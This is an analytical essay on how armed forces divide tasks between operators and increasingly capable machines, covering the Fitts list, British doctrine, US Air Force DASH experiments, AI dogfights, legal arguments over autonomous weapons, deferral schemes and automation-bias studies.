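# How to allocate military tasks between people and machines once machines perform better

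## How military tasks have been divided between people and machines

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers and planners decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Armed forces have had to make and justify these decisions for as long as they have had automatic equipment. An autopilot holds an aircraft on the course the pilot chooses. Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, can find, track and fire at a target by itself, but the crew decides when to switch it into that mode.

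Militaries have usually justified how they divide tasks between people and machines by performance. Under capability-based allocation, each task goes to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. For decades this intuitive rule also preserved a large role for the operator (the service member who would otherwise do the task or who supervises the machine doing it), because machines were poor at most of what operators do. Under the same rule, however, a task goes to the machine once the machine makes better decisions than the operator.

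### The Fitts list

The best-known version of the rule comes from civil aviation. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared people with the machines of the day and listed six human strengths and five mechanical ones. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University and nine other psychologists wrote the report for a US board that was planning future air traffic control, and they wanted a general answer to what a human controller should still do. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

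The psychologists counted perceiving patterns, improvising, and reasoning inductively (drawing a general principle from many particular cases) among the human strengths. They illustrated pattern perception with a driver who recognises his own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust. Machines were better at repetitive work, at doing many things at once, and at responding quickly and with great force. Pilots whom experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented in the air took 1.55 seconds on average to begin righting the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner.

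Machines are still better at the tasks in the machine column, and they can now do much of what is in the human column. Software recognises faces and vehicles. Machine learning, which derives general rules from examples, is a form of the inductive reasoning that no machine could do in 1951. Long-term recall was another of the six human entries, and computers now store and retrieve far more than any person can remember. It is harder to say whether people or machines are better at improvisation and judgement, because so much depends on the task. None of this refutes the report, which warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

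Even in 1951, they treated relative performance as one consideration among several. They wanted human jobs to be active and interesting, since bored people stop paying attention. They worried that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose skill at manual flying, and they counted training and maintenance among the costs of any design. But the list is short and easy to copy, and people repeated it without these other considerations.

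### Objections, and why the list survived

Taken literally, the list leads to what engineers call the left-over principle, under which machines get every task they do better and people get the rest. The remaining tasks may not make up a job that anyone can do well. An operator may spend long stretches watching, with only a few rare and difficult tasks to perform.

The set of tasks left to people also shrinks. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that if a person can be compared to a machine, a machine can replace that person. To make the comparison, engineers must describe the human's work in mechanical terms, and a description exact enough for that gives them much of what they need to build the machine. Fitts had written a year earlier that if nobody can build a machine to match a person at some function, that shows only how little psychologists understand about how the person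 does it. By then he was calling his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". This objection matters most to anyone who wants to defend a human role in military decisions, because it implies that a role based on superior performance lasts only until somebody understands the task.

Another complaint concerns how tasks depend on one another. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, criticised the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The 1951 report contains an example. US control centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, and in most centres the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. Although nobody had reallocated the assistant's tasks, the assistant could no longer help with much of the work or learn the controller's job by watching.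 Fitts and colleagues thought that the aviation authorities might have to open special schools to make up for the lost training. Similarly, if software triples the number of targets that analysts in a targeting cell propose, it can change the job of the officer who approves strikes, even if that officer's formal duties stay the same.

Even so, a review of practice in 1997 found that designers still used the Fitts list, or some variant of it, more than any other method of function allocation. The most likely reason is that designers can use it to decide whether to automate a task. Critics who prefer to talk about teamwork between people and machines offer many things to consider, but a designer who has considered them all may still not know whether to automate a given task. The critics also did not dispute the comparisons themselves. Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the list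 then in circulation were correct, but he rejected comparison as a basis for dividing the work.

### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers usually describe an allocation with two phrases. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until that person approves, as when an air-defence crew must authorise every launch. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while that person watches and can intervene, as when the battery fires automatically and the crew can only call off an engagement.

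In their 1951 report, written before these phrases were in use, Fitts and colleagues sketched four possible futures for the air traffic controller: full automation, automation with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. The psychologists distrusted the second arrangement, which is close to what is now called a person on the loop, because people who watch a machine for long periods with little to do become inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. They also cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have been following the situation all along. The psychologists suggested having machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would, for instance, make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of air. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind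 the report, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute this low view of human monitors, and thought that research could settle the matter.

Both phrases describe an arrangement. They leave open why a person should be part of it, and for which actions.

### The British concept note of 2018

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), also known as Joint Concept Note 1/18, considers how to divide tasks between people and machines. It was meant to guide the development of future forces and help frame policy on automation. Its reasoning is similar to Fitts's. As a rule of thumb, it asks how readily people can codify a task, because a machine is more likely to be able to do the work when the rules, the measures of success and the features to be recognised are clearer. How hard the work feels to a person is a poor guide. For example, accounting, insurance estimates and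 medical diagnostics were proving open to automation, while waiting on tables was not.

Tasks that involve context and ambiguity stay with people. The ministry's example is an assault through a city, where a soldier has to judge whether an armed figure is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun. The planners argued that machines were bad at this kind of judgement and tended to fail outright in situations far from their training data, whereas a person's response, even if imperfect, would usually be of some use. They expected people to keep the advantage in understanding context "for a long time".

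The planners agreed with the critics. They rejected the left-over principle, more or less by name, because automating whatever one can and leaving people to fill the gaps produces systems that are cheap but less resilient and less effective. They also gave a reason for allocation that doesn't depend on who performs better, which is that human attention is scarce. In British trials in 2016, operators could actively handle four or five uncrewed systems at once, provided that none of them needed concentrated attention. Other trials had shown that one person could control 80 or more aircraft when the swarm appeared to the operator as a single entity. At those ratios, a force with many machines and few people cannot keep a person in the loop for every movement of every machine, so it has to choose which tasks get human attention.

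The ministry cited chess as evidence that teams of people and machines beat machines alone. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. In 2005 a "freestyle" tournament let entrants combine people and computers however they liked. Two American amateurs with three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who had powerful machines of their own. The amateurs were good at directing their computers to search particular positions very deeply. The note quotes Kasparov's conclusion that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone".

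The result supports one claim that matters to armed forces, that skill at managing machines can count for more than skill at the task. But it is weak evidence for a lasting human role. It comes from one tournament, played with the chess programs of 2005, and the amateurs could add something because those programs still missed things that a well-directed search would find. It doesn't show what a person adds once the program stops missing them. A footnote in the same document mentions AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that taught itself chess to the highest level in four hours. Chess is also an odd example, because the ministry's own rule of thumb would give it to the machine. It is about as codified as a human activity can be, and the ministry listed game playing among the things that algorithms do well.

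### Augment, parallel, supersede

The ministry limited its comparison of human and machine strengths to "the era of narrow AI", meaning systems that developers have optimised for specific tasks. It excluded artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do everything a human brain can do equally well, and added that the note's assumptions and deductions would stop being valid if the era of general intelligence approached. The general-purpose models of 2026 already fit the narrow category badly, because they write, program and plan without anyone rebuilding them for each job.

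In the same document, the planners predict that the role of machines will grow even within the narrow era, in three overlapping phases that they chose not to date. In the *augment* phase, existing forces get modest help from machines, such as remotely operated aircraft or software for a single job like recognising faces. In the *parallel* phase, machines work beside older equipment as equals. In the *supersede* phase, they make some existing capabilities obsolete, though not all. The planners modelled these phases on naval aviation. Aircraft began as scouts and spotters for battleships' guns, then fought alongside the battleships, and by 1941 carrier aircraft dominated war at sea.

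These phases describe equipment and contain little directly about decisions. In one of the ministry's examples of superseding, a tank becomes useless because swarms of cheap drones have destroyed its fuel trucks, which raises no question about who should decide what. The other example, uncrewed combat aircraft that operate faster than human reaction speeds and out-anticipate their opponents, does raise that question because the machine now makes tactical decisions better than the pilot. The advice to leave people the tasks they do better can therefore no longer be used to determine what the pilot's successor on the ground should do, and the account of the supersede phase provides no other rule.

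Elsewhere in the note, the UK Ministry of Defence held that the assessment of risk "will remain a human responsibility", and that people must oversee fast tactical systems to notice unexpected behaviour and step in when the machine faces a situation it can't handle. Such oversight depends on people still being able to spot the machine's mistakes. The ministry also wrote that some highly automated weapons could turn out to comply better with the law of armed conflict, and that a state might then find it hard to justify not using them.

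### British doctrine since 2018

No later British document appears to have replaced the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018). The note's official publication page carried no notice of withdrawal in May 2026, and the ministry's September 2025 concept for command and control lists the note among the papers it is based on.

That newer concept, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), does shift the argument somewhat. It looks ahead only to about 2030, and it accepts that making sense of the data from modern sensors will exceed human cognitive capabilities and that algorithms may replace some staff work altogether. It still says people must remain at the heart of command, to exercise judgement, maintain ethical boundaries and keep things running when technology fails. The first reason repeats the older argument that people are more capable,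 but the other two could hold even if machines made better decisions. The ministry did not develop these reasons into a way of dividing tasks between people and machines. It asked for a person to keep "overall control and accountability" and called military decision-making by autonomous systems alone an unlikely and unwanted legal outcome.

In June 2026 the leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence wrote to all staff in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They described AI models as having passed PhD-level intelligence, which is far beyond the narrow tools of 2018. They promised a new strategic approach to AI, a plan for doctrine, and an outline of the future mix of forces "under increased automation", but gave no rule for deciding which tasks should stay with people. John Healey, who signed the letter as Defence Secretary, has since resigned, and Dan Jarvis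 and then Wes Streeting have held the post (*UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, 2026). The change of ministers has not slowed the push for AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, described the new government as strengthening its commitment to AI, and by November Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, was raising concerns about human control over British targeting plans.

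The question left by the 2018 note is still open. If a machine makes a decision better than the officer who used to make it, why involve the officer, and in which decisions? The possible answers are allocation criteria, which are properties of a task or action that might settle who should handle it, such as whether anyone can undo it, check it or be held legally responsible for it. A useful criterion must give a reason for human involvement even when the human is less accurate than the machine. A force must also be able to apply it, both when planning an operation and under pressure once the operation has begun.

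## When a machine counts as better than the operator

Allocating tasks by capability requires comparing the machine with the operator. The machine counts as better at a task if it scores higher on a stated measure of quality, on the same cases, under the conditions in which the force will use it, and within the time the situation allows. Changing the measure, cases, conditions or time limit can change the result.

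Suppose a machine correctly classifies 95 of 100 vehicles and an operator 90. The machine is better on average, but if all five of its errors involve vehicles under camouflage netting, and the operator gets those five right, the operator may be better at classifying vehicles under netting. The average is enough for a planner who must assign all the vehicles to one or the other, but a planner who can divide them needs to know which kinds of vehicles each tends to misclassify.

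Speed and quality are separate measures, though announcements about military software tend to report them together. How much speed matters depends on the deadline. If an air-defence crew has 30 seconds to decide, a fairly good machine that answers in time is better than an expert who needs ten minutes to give a perfect answer. For an officer who has until the next morning, a fast machine mostly provides more options and more time to check them.

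An error rate from a test also holds only for cases like those in the test, and in war the enemy chooses many of the cases. An opponent who discovers that the software mistakes covered lorries for missile launchers will put out more covered lorries. This is a reason to test both the software and the operator against someone who is trying to deceive them. It isn't a reason to prefer people in general, because enemies fool people too.

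Finally, a test may cover only part of the decision. Choosing a weapon for a target is a narrower task than deciding whether to attack, and errors accumulate when a decision requires several narrow tasks. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and machines directly in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software developers and military operators spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools and testing them in a simulated battle.

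In DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, crews had to pick the best available weapon system to destroy a target that somebody had already identified. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do this without help, then wrote software for it. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, and it is unclear who could check them all. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and changing a single algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

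Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran the experiment, gave a less enthusiastic account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in about 16 minutes. Those figures are far from thirty to one, so the two accounts may be based on different counts. Not all of the software's plans were viable. Claude said it had proposed, for example, a weapon with an infrared sensor despite cloud and bad weather. Software with that flaw could match the operators on average and still be the wrong choice on a cloudy day. Claude partly blamed the short preparation time, and he expected a person to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

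In DASH 3, in September 2025, teams had the larger task of generating whole courses of action, such as a bomber's approach to a target together with the refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and suppression of air defences it would need. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reported that the machines took less than a minute and that 97% of the best machine solutions were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

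This compares the best machine with typical humans. When seven teams compete, the winner's score somewhat overstates its ability, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but Henley gave no figures for either comparison. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points. Comparing the best machine with typical crews is also realistic, because a force will buy the best software it can find and give it to the crews it has.

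Weather is a more serious gap. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 therefore provides little evidence about whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. A plan that counted as viable may also have needed more work. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The organisers watched for fabricated or irrelevant outputs and saw none.

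Two follow-ups in 2026 provided more evidence about speed than about quality. In May the Air Force chained three subtasks for the first time: recommending actions against a target, matching weapons to those actions, and adding the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. This is one team's experience, and Henley reported no accuracy scores with it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that data analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

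In the next DASH, in July, teams again built tools to recommend actions and generate plans, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). The scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement. In the same article, Henley again gave no comparison of human and machine accuracy. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", which will make it harder to count valid plans. Of the results the Air Force has announced from these four events, only the 97% against 48% in DASH 3 shows machines clearly beating people on quality.

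The experiments also compared machines with the staff who prepare options for a general, and did not test whether a machine would choose among those options better than the general. Ohlund explained after the May experiment that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares options for a general. Ohlund wants computers to do that preparation.

### AI pilots

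Air combat is simpler to compare because a dogfight can have a winner. The US Air Force flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023 with a modified F-16 called VISTA. Fortune (2024) reported that after about two dozen similar flights, some versions of the software were already beating human pilots. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in an AI-flown F-16 while it fought a crewed one. He told Defense One (2024) that neither side had a clear edge, but that the human opponent was highly skilled, with at least 2,000 flight hours, and that a less experienced pilot would have lost.

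By July 2026 the work had moved to ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet. The aircraft was fitted with a kit that keeps the onboard pilot "on the loop", supervising the AI, and includes a switch between human and AI control.

A dogfight is still a subtask. The software has to manoeuvre into a position from which it could launch a missile, but it does not have to work out whether the other aircraft is hostile or whether shooting it down is wise. DARPA's next step is combat between several aircraft beyond visual range, where a pilot relies on sensors that an enemy can jam or deceive. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform there and how far people could trust it.

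### Kendall's rule

At the Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026), an online discussion of his book *Lethal Autonomy* on 16 July, Kendall drew a general conclusion from these flights. Stassis (2026) reported in *‘Let the AI do it’* that Kendall said that once AI does a better job than a person of deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it". This applies capability-based allocation to the decision that most people would be slowest to hand over.

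Under Kendall's conditions, the force must be confident that the machine is better, which means testing that it does exactly what its designers intended, under specific rules. The machine should also start out better than the human at their best, a stricter standard than that of DASH 3, which used typical human plans for comparison. Kendall also wanted operators to practise often in intensive simulations, so that trainers could see which of the operators' interventions had been necessary.

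Kendall's standard is harder to apply in combat than in the examples given for it. One example is a rifle range, where a soldier must decide whether to shoot at each pop-up target. Kendall found it easy to imagine AI being perfect at this. But on a range, somebody knows the right answer for every target, and no target is disguised as something else. Neither is true on a battlefield, so a force could meet the standard on the range without knowing whether it had met it in combat.

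The other example is a traffic stop. Kendall said many Americans would rather be pulled over by a robot than by a police officer, because engineers can program a robot not to shoot at all, or to shoot only if a certain event happens. An officer who hesitates may die, whereas a robot can wait and find out more. This makes the robot better in a way that has little to do with perception, but the advantage depends on what the machine is protecting. A gun that defends a ship's crew against missiles has no more time to wait than the crew would.

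### Heller's argument from the law of war

The fullest case that machines will outperform soldiers concerns legal compliance. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, took on the critics of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has switched them on. Kevin Jon Heller is a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen. The argument has five premises:

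1. A force may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation if it would comply with the law of war there at least as well as human soldiers.
2. Most of what the law requires soldiers to recognise is visible, and does not depend on reading anyone's mind.
3. Machines can recognise visible signs as well as people can, or soon will.
4. Soldiers in combat often misjudge what they see.
5. Machines will go on improving, and soldiers mostly will not.

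Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. States have a duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and on Heller's reading of it, a state that could spare civilians by using such a weapon would then have to use it.

Some critics reject the relative standard in the first premise. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the framing of humans against machines. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, hold that the law assumes human agency and that killing has a moral meaning a machine cannot grasp, so it makes no sense to judge humans and machines by the same measure of effectiveness. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered that anyone who holds this view must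 reject the machine even if it would kill fewer civilians. That is correct, and some critics would accept it, because they grant that the machine might be better but deny that this settles whether to use it.

Bo's practical point is harder to answer. Heller quotes Bo as saying that machine errors are difficult to compare with human errors if nobody has statistics on the human ones. Heller replied that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. But Heller also puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, situation by situation, so a state with no error rate for its own soldiers in night-time house searches, for example, cannot meet that burden for those searches, however good its machine is.

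Visible signs settle many legal questions about who may be attacked. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever the soldier intends. Soldiers surrender by raising their hands or waving a white flag, and one who has decided to give up but shows no sign of it remains a target. A civilian who fires at troops or carries ammunition to the front line loses protection by doing so. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has objected that signs of surrender vary between countries and units, so recognising them means recognising an intention. An enemy can also fake surrender. Heller answers that people are bad at detecting fakes too, because otherwise enemies would have stopped using them.

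Heller concedes that machines would not outperform people in every case. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing to reveal that the children are playing, Heller accepts that a person would be better placed to understand what is happening. Machines also struggle with proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Heller doubts that soldiers weigh the two any better. If they don't, the comparison between machines and soldiers remains undecided.

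The evidence for the third premise was poor. Heller cited software that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, and a weapon detector that identified certain types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic pointed out that the first figure came from company material and the second from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. They added that such systems are prone to fail when the data differ even slightly from their training data, as they will where people hide and use camouflage. These objections weaken the evidence but don't show that the premise is false, and machine perception has improved since. Heller was too cautious about common sense, writing in 2023 that a machine would probably need artificial general intelligence to have it, and that this was still decades away if it ever came. The general-purpose models of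 2026 make that timescale look long.

Heller's strongest material concerns soldiers. To make the toy-gun case realistic, Heller asks the reader to picture a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified, and recently saw a close friend die. Being able to read a mother's face correctly helps little if the soldier is in no state to do it. Schwarz and Renic accept that soldiers are flawed, but accuse Heller of comparing them with an ideal machine. Their example of a real machine is Project Maven, a US system that proposes targets and may require a human to approve as many as 80 an hour. They are right that the comparison should include the hurried approvals and bad data that come with the machine, but for the same reason it should also include the recruit's exhaustion and distress.

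Schwarz and Renic call the premise that machines will one day morally outperform people in battle "an article of faith." Heller replies that machines can train on far more situations than soldiers can, and that no exercise can expose a soldier to a realistic fear of death. Of the five premises, this one has held up best. But it doesn't specify when machines will be better, and general progress is not evidence that a particular machine is ready for use in a specific place.

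Bo's remaining objection is that armies mostly combine people and machines, so few commanders need to know which performs better alone. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* offers a more useful comparison, between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. Heller grants much of this but notes that some states, including Ukraine, do use such weapons to replace soldiers directly.

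In 2023 Heller expected superior accuracy to make machines significantly better than soldiers at avoiding disproportionate harm, even in close urban combat. But by 2025 Heller thought machines might take decades to comply with the law as well as soldiers do in dense urban fighting, or might never manage it, though they might soon overtake people in the air and at sea. The argument is therefore most convincing where there are few civilians to confuse with combatants.

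### Comparative advantage

Even if the machine is better at every task, economists have a reason to give the operator some of the work. The principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo's 1817 writing on trade, holds that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least other work.

Suppose a headquarters has one machine and one officer. In an hour, the machine can review 100 strike proposals or 100 supply requests. The officer, working to the same standard, can review five proposals or 20 requests. The machine is better at both tasks. But in the time each takes to review one strike proposal, the machine could review one supply request and the officer could review four. The officer should therefore take the supply requests. An hour of the officer's work clears 20 of them, which frees the machine for 12 minutes, long enough to review 20 more strike proposals.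 If the officer reviewed strike proposals instead, the headquarters would gain only five.

So a person who is worse than the machine at every task can still do useful work. But this does not help anyone who hopes to keep people in charge of grave decisions, because in the example the officer handles supplies while the machine reviews strikes. Under comparative advantage, people get the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest, which are not necessarily the tasks with the highest stakes.

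The argument also assumes that machine time is scarce. If the headquarters can start a second copy of the software for a few pence, the officer's hour saves only 12 minutes of computing and is worth no more than that computing costs. That cost may be very low, since two companies in DASH 2 produced 6,000 solutions in an hour. Machine capacity can still run short, for instance on a small drone when the enemy has jammed its link to a data centre, but such jamming will often cut the drone off from its operator as well.

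### Passing selected cases to the operator

A more promising arrangement is for the machine to handle most cases and refer to a person those in which it is least certain. This could help because a machine that is more accurate than the operator on average may still be less accurate in some cases.

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It flags 100 cases as doubtful, and those 100 contain 25 of its errors. The flags are informative, since 100 cases picked at random would contain about five errors. If the operator decides the flagged cases instead, the machine's 25 errors among the other 900 remain, and the operator's errors replace the 25 in the flagged group.

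| Operator's accuracy on flagged cases | Operator's errors | Machine's errors on the other 900 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| 75% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 85% | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 95% | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The machine alone makes 50 errors, so deferring helps only if the operator is right on more than 75% of the flagged cases, which is the machine's own accuracy on them. An operator who is right 90% of the time overall is less accurate than this machine, at 95%, and could still improve the result. But the overall figure is not the one that counts. Cases that are hard for the machine, such as a blurred image or a half-hidden vehicle, are often hard for people too. If the same operator manages only 70% on them, the total rises to 55 errors and the force would do better to leave the machine alone. (All this assumes that the operator decides afresh. Seeing the machine's answer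 can make a person more accurate or less.)

Before an operation, a force can test whether the operator is more accurate than the machine on the cases the machine flags as uncertain. It can give both the same recorded cases, with known answers, and compare their scores on the flagged ones. During the operation, the software can route cases automatically. However, this arrangement is vulnerable to changing conditions. If bad weather raises the number of flagged cases from 100 to 400 in every 1,000, the operator has four times the work and is probably less accurate. Enemy deception is a worse problem, because the most effective deception is one that the machine accepts with confidence. The machine doesn't flag those cases, so the operator never sees them.

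Deferral gives a reason to involve a person who is less accurate than the machine on average, but only if that person is more accurate on the flagged cases. It still allocates work by capability, only case by case, so the reason for involving a person weakens as machines improve. Suppose the next version of the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and flags 100 cases that contain ten of those errors. The operator must now be right on more than 90% of the flagged cases to reduce the total. An operator who is right on 85% of them cut the errors from 50 to 40 under the old version, but would raise them from 20 to 25 under the new one.

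## What a less accurate human can still add to a decision

A force may have reasons to involve a person even when the machine is better than the operator at the doubtful cases as well. People who make more mistakes than the machine can still catch some of its mistakes. It may also matter that a person makes the decision, even if they make it less well.

A human role is *corrective* when its purpose is to catch or reduce machine errors. An officer who compares the coordinates of a proposed strike with a second map has a corrective role, and if the comparison never prevented a mistake, the force could drop it without loss. A role is *constitutive* when it matters that a person decides, whatever the effect on accuracy. Many people would object to a machine that passed prison sentences, even if its sentences were more consistent than a judge's, because they want somebody with authority to have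 decided. Legal and moral arguments for a human decider in war are often constitutive. Experiments can show that a corrective role doesn't work. They can also measure how much a constitutive role reduces accuracy, but they can't refute the case for it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the same two words differently. They call a person in the loop constitutive, like a gate, and a person on the loop corrective, like a switch. These definitions don't specify the person's purpose. An officer who must approve every strike is constitutive in their sense, even if the force wants the approval only as a check for mistakes.

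Baum and Laux also warn that someone who approves every decision without real judgement isn't overseeing anything. Such a person catches no errors and has hardly made a decision. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) used information theory to estimate how much of an outcome comes from the person and how much from the machine, with autonomous weapons as their main application. They called broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading, because such policies give designers no real guidance on how to involve people.

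### Experiments on people working with AI

The corrective role is difficult because the organisation is relying on people to monitor a system it built to improve on people, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop*. They add that the combination can perform worse than either the person or the machine alone, for instance when the person slows the machine down or when the machine's speed leaves the person no time to think.

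In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected much of the evidence on how often this happens. They combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes, each measuring the difference between two groups' scores in one comparison.

The measure they use, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for small samples. This puts experiments with different scoring systems on one scale. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If people with AI help average 75.3, g is 0.53. When scores follow a bell curve, the average person with help does better than about 70% of people without it.

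Vaccaro and colleagues found that average benefit, 0.53, when they compared people using AI with people working alone. But the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with a g of -0.35, which would be a loss of 3.5 points on the imaginary test.

The 0.53 is the relevant figure for a force that will keep its analysts and is deciding whether to give them AI. If the force already has the AI and wants to know whether analysts still improve its decisions, the -0.35 is more relevant. That figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because most experimenters did not report how the AI performed alone.

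The same team had found a similar pattern with older kinds of AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.23). Combining them gave better results than either alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = -0.54). In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

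In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. When a person gave the final answer with the AI's help, accuracy was 69%, lower than the AI's alone. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, less accurate people are more likely to overrule the AI when it is right.

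In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which the person and the AI divided some of the work did better, relative to the best single performer, than combinations in which they did not. This is a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that an officer may contribute more by doing a separate part of the task, such as finding out whether a school near the target is in use, than by reconsidering the machine's whole recommendation.

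These averages are a poor guide to combat. The 2026 analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI, so it leaves out conventional classifiers, such as those that pick out vehicles in radar images. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is weak evidence about any particular use. Laboratory participants are not under attack, and they are seldom exhausted or frightened. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Combat may also degrade the machine, so these studies can't show whether a person would help more or less there. But they do remove the presumption that adding a person makes a decision safer, so a force that gives somebody the job of correcting the machine should have to show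 that this works.

### Automation bias

A person who is supposed to correct a machine can fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. They were told that some of the advice came from an AI and some from a human analyst, and that the adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in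 2022.

The test for automation bias used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. In the subset of those rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing. They hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers.

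This is fairly good news for armed forces, and Kahn and colleagues think training may explain it, though they can't prove that. But the cadets' situation may differ from that of a targeting cell. They committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas staff who review a machine's proposals see the proposal first. The cadets also had no long experience with an adviser that was nearly always right. And the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alarm.

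Such experience may make people careless. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the proportion of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The paper also cites a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A reviewer may therefore miss a larger share of the machine's errors as the machine improves.

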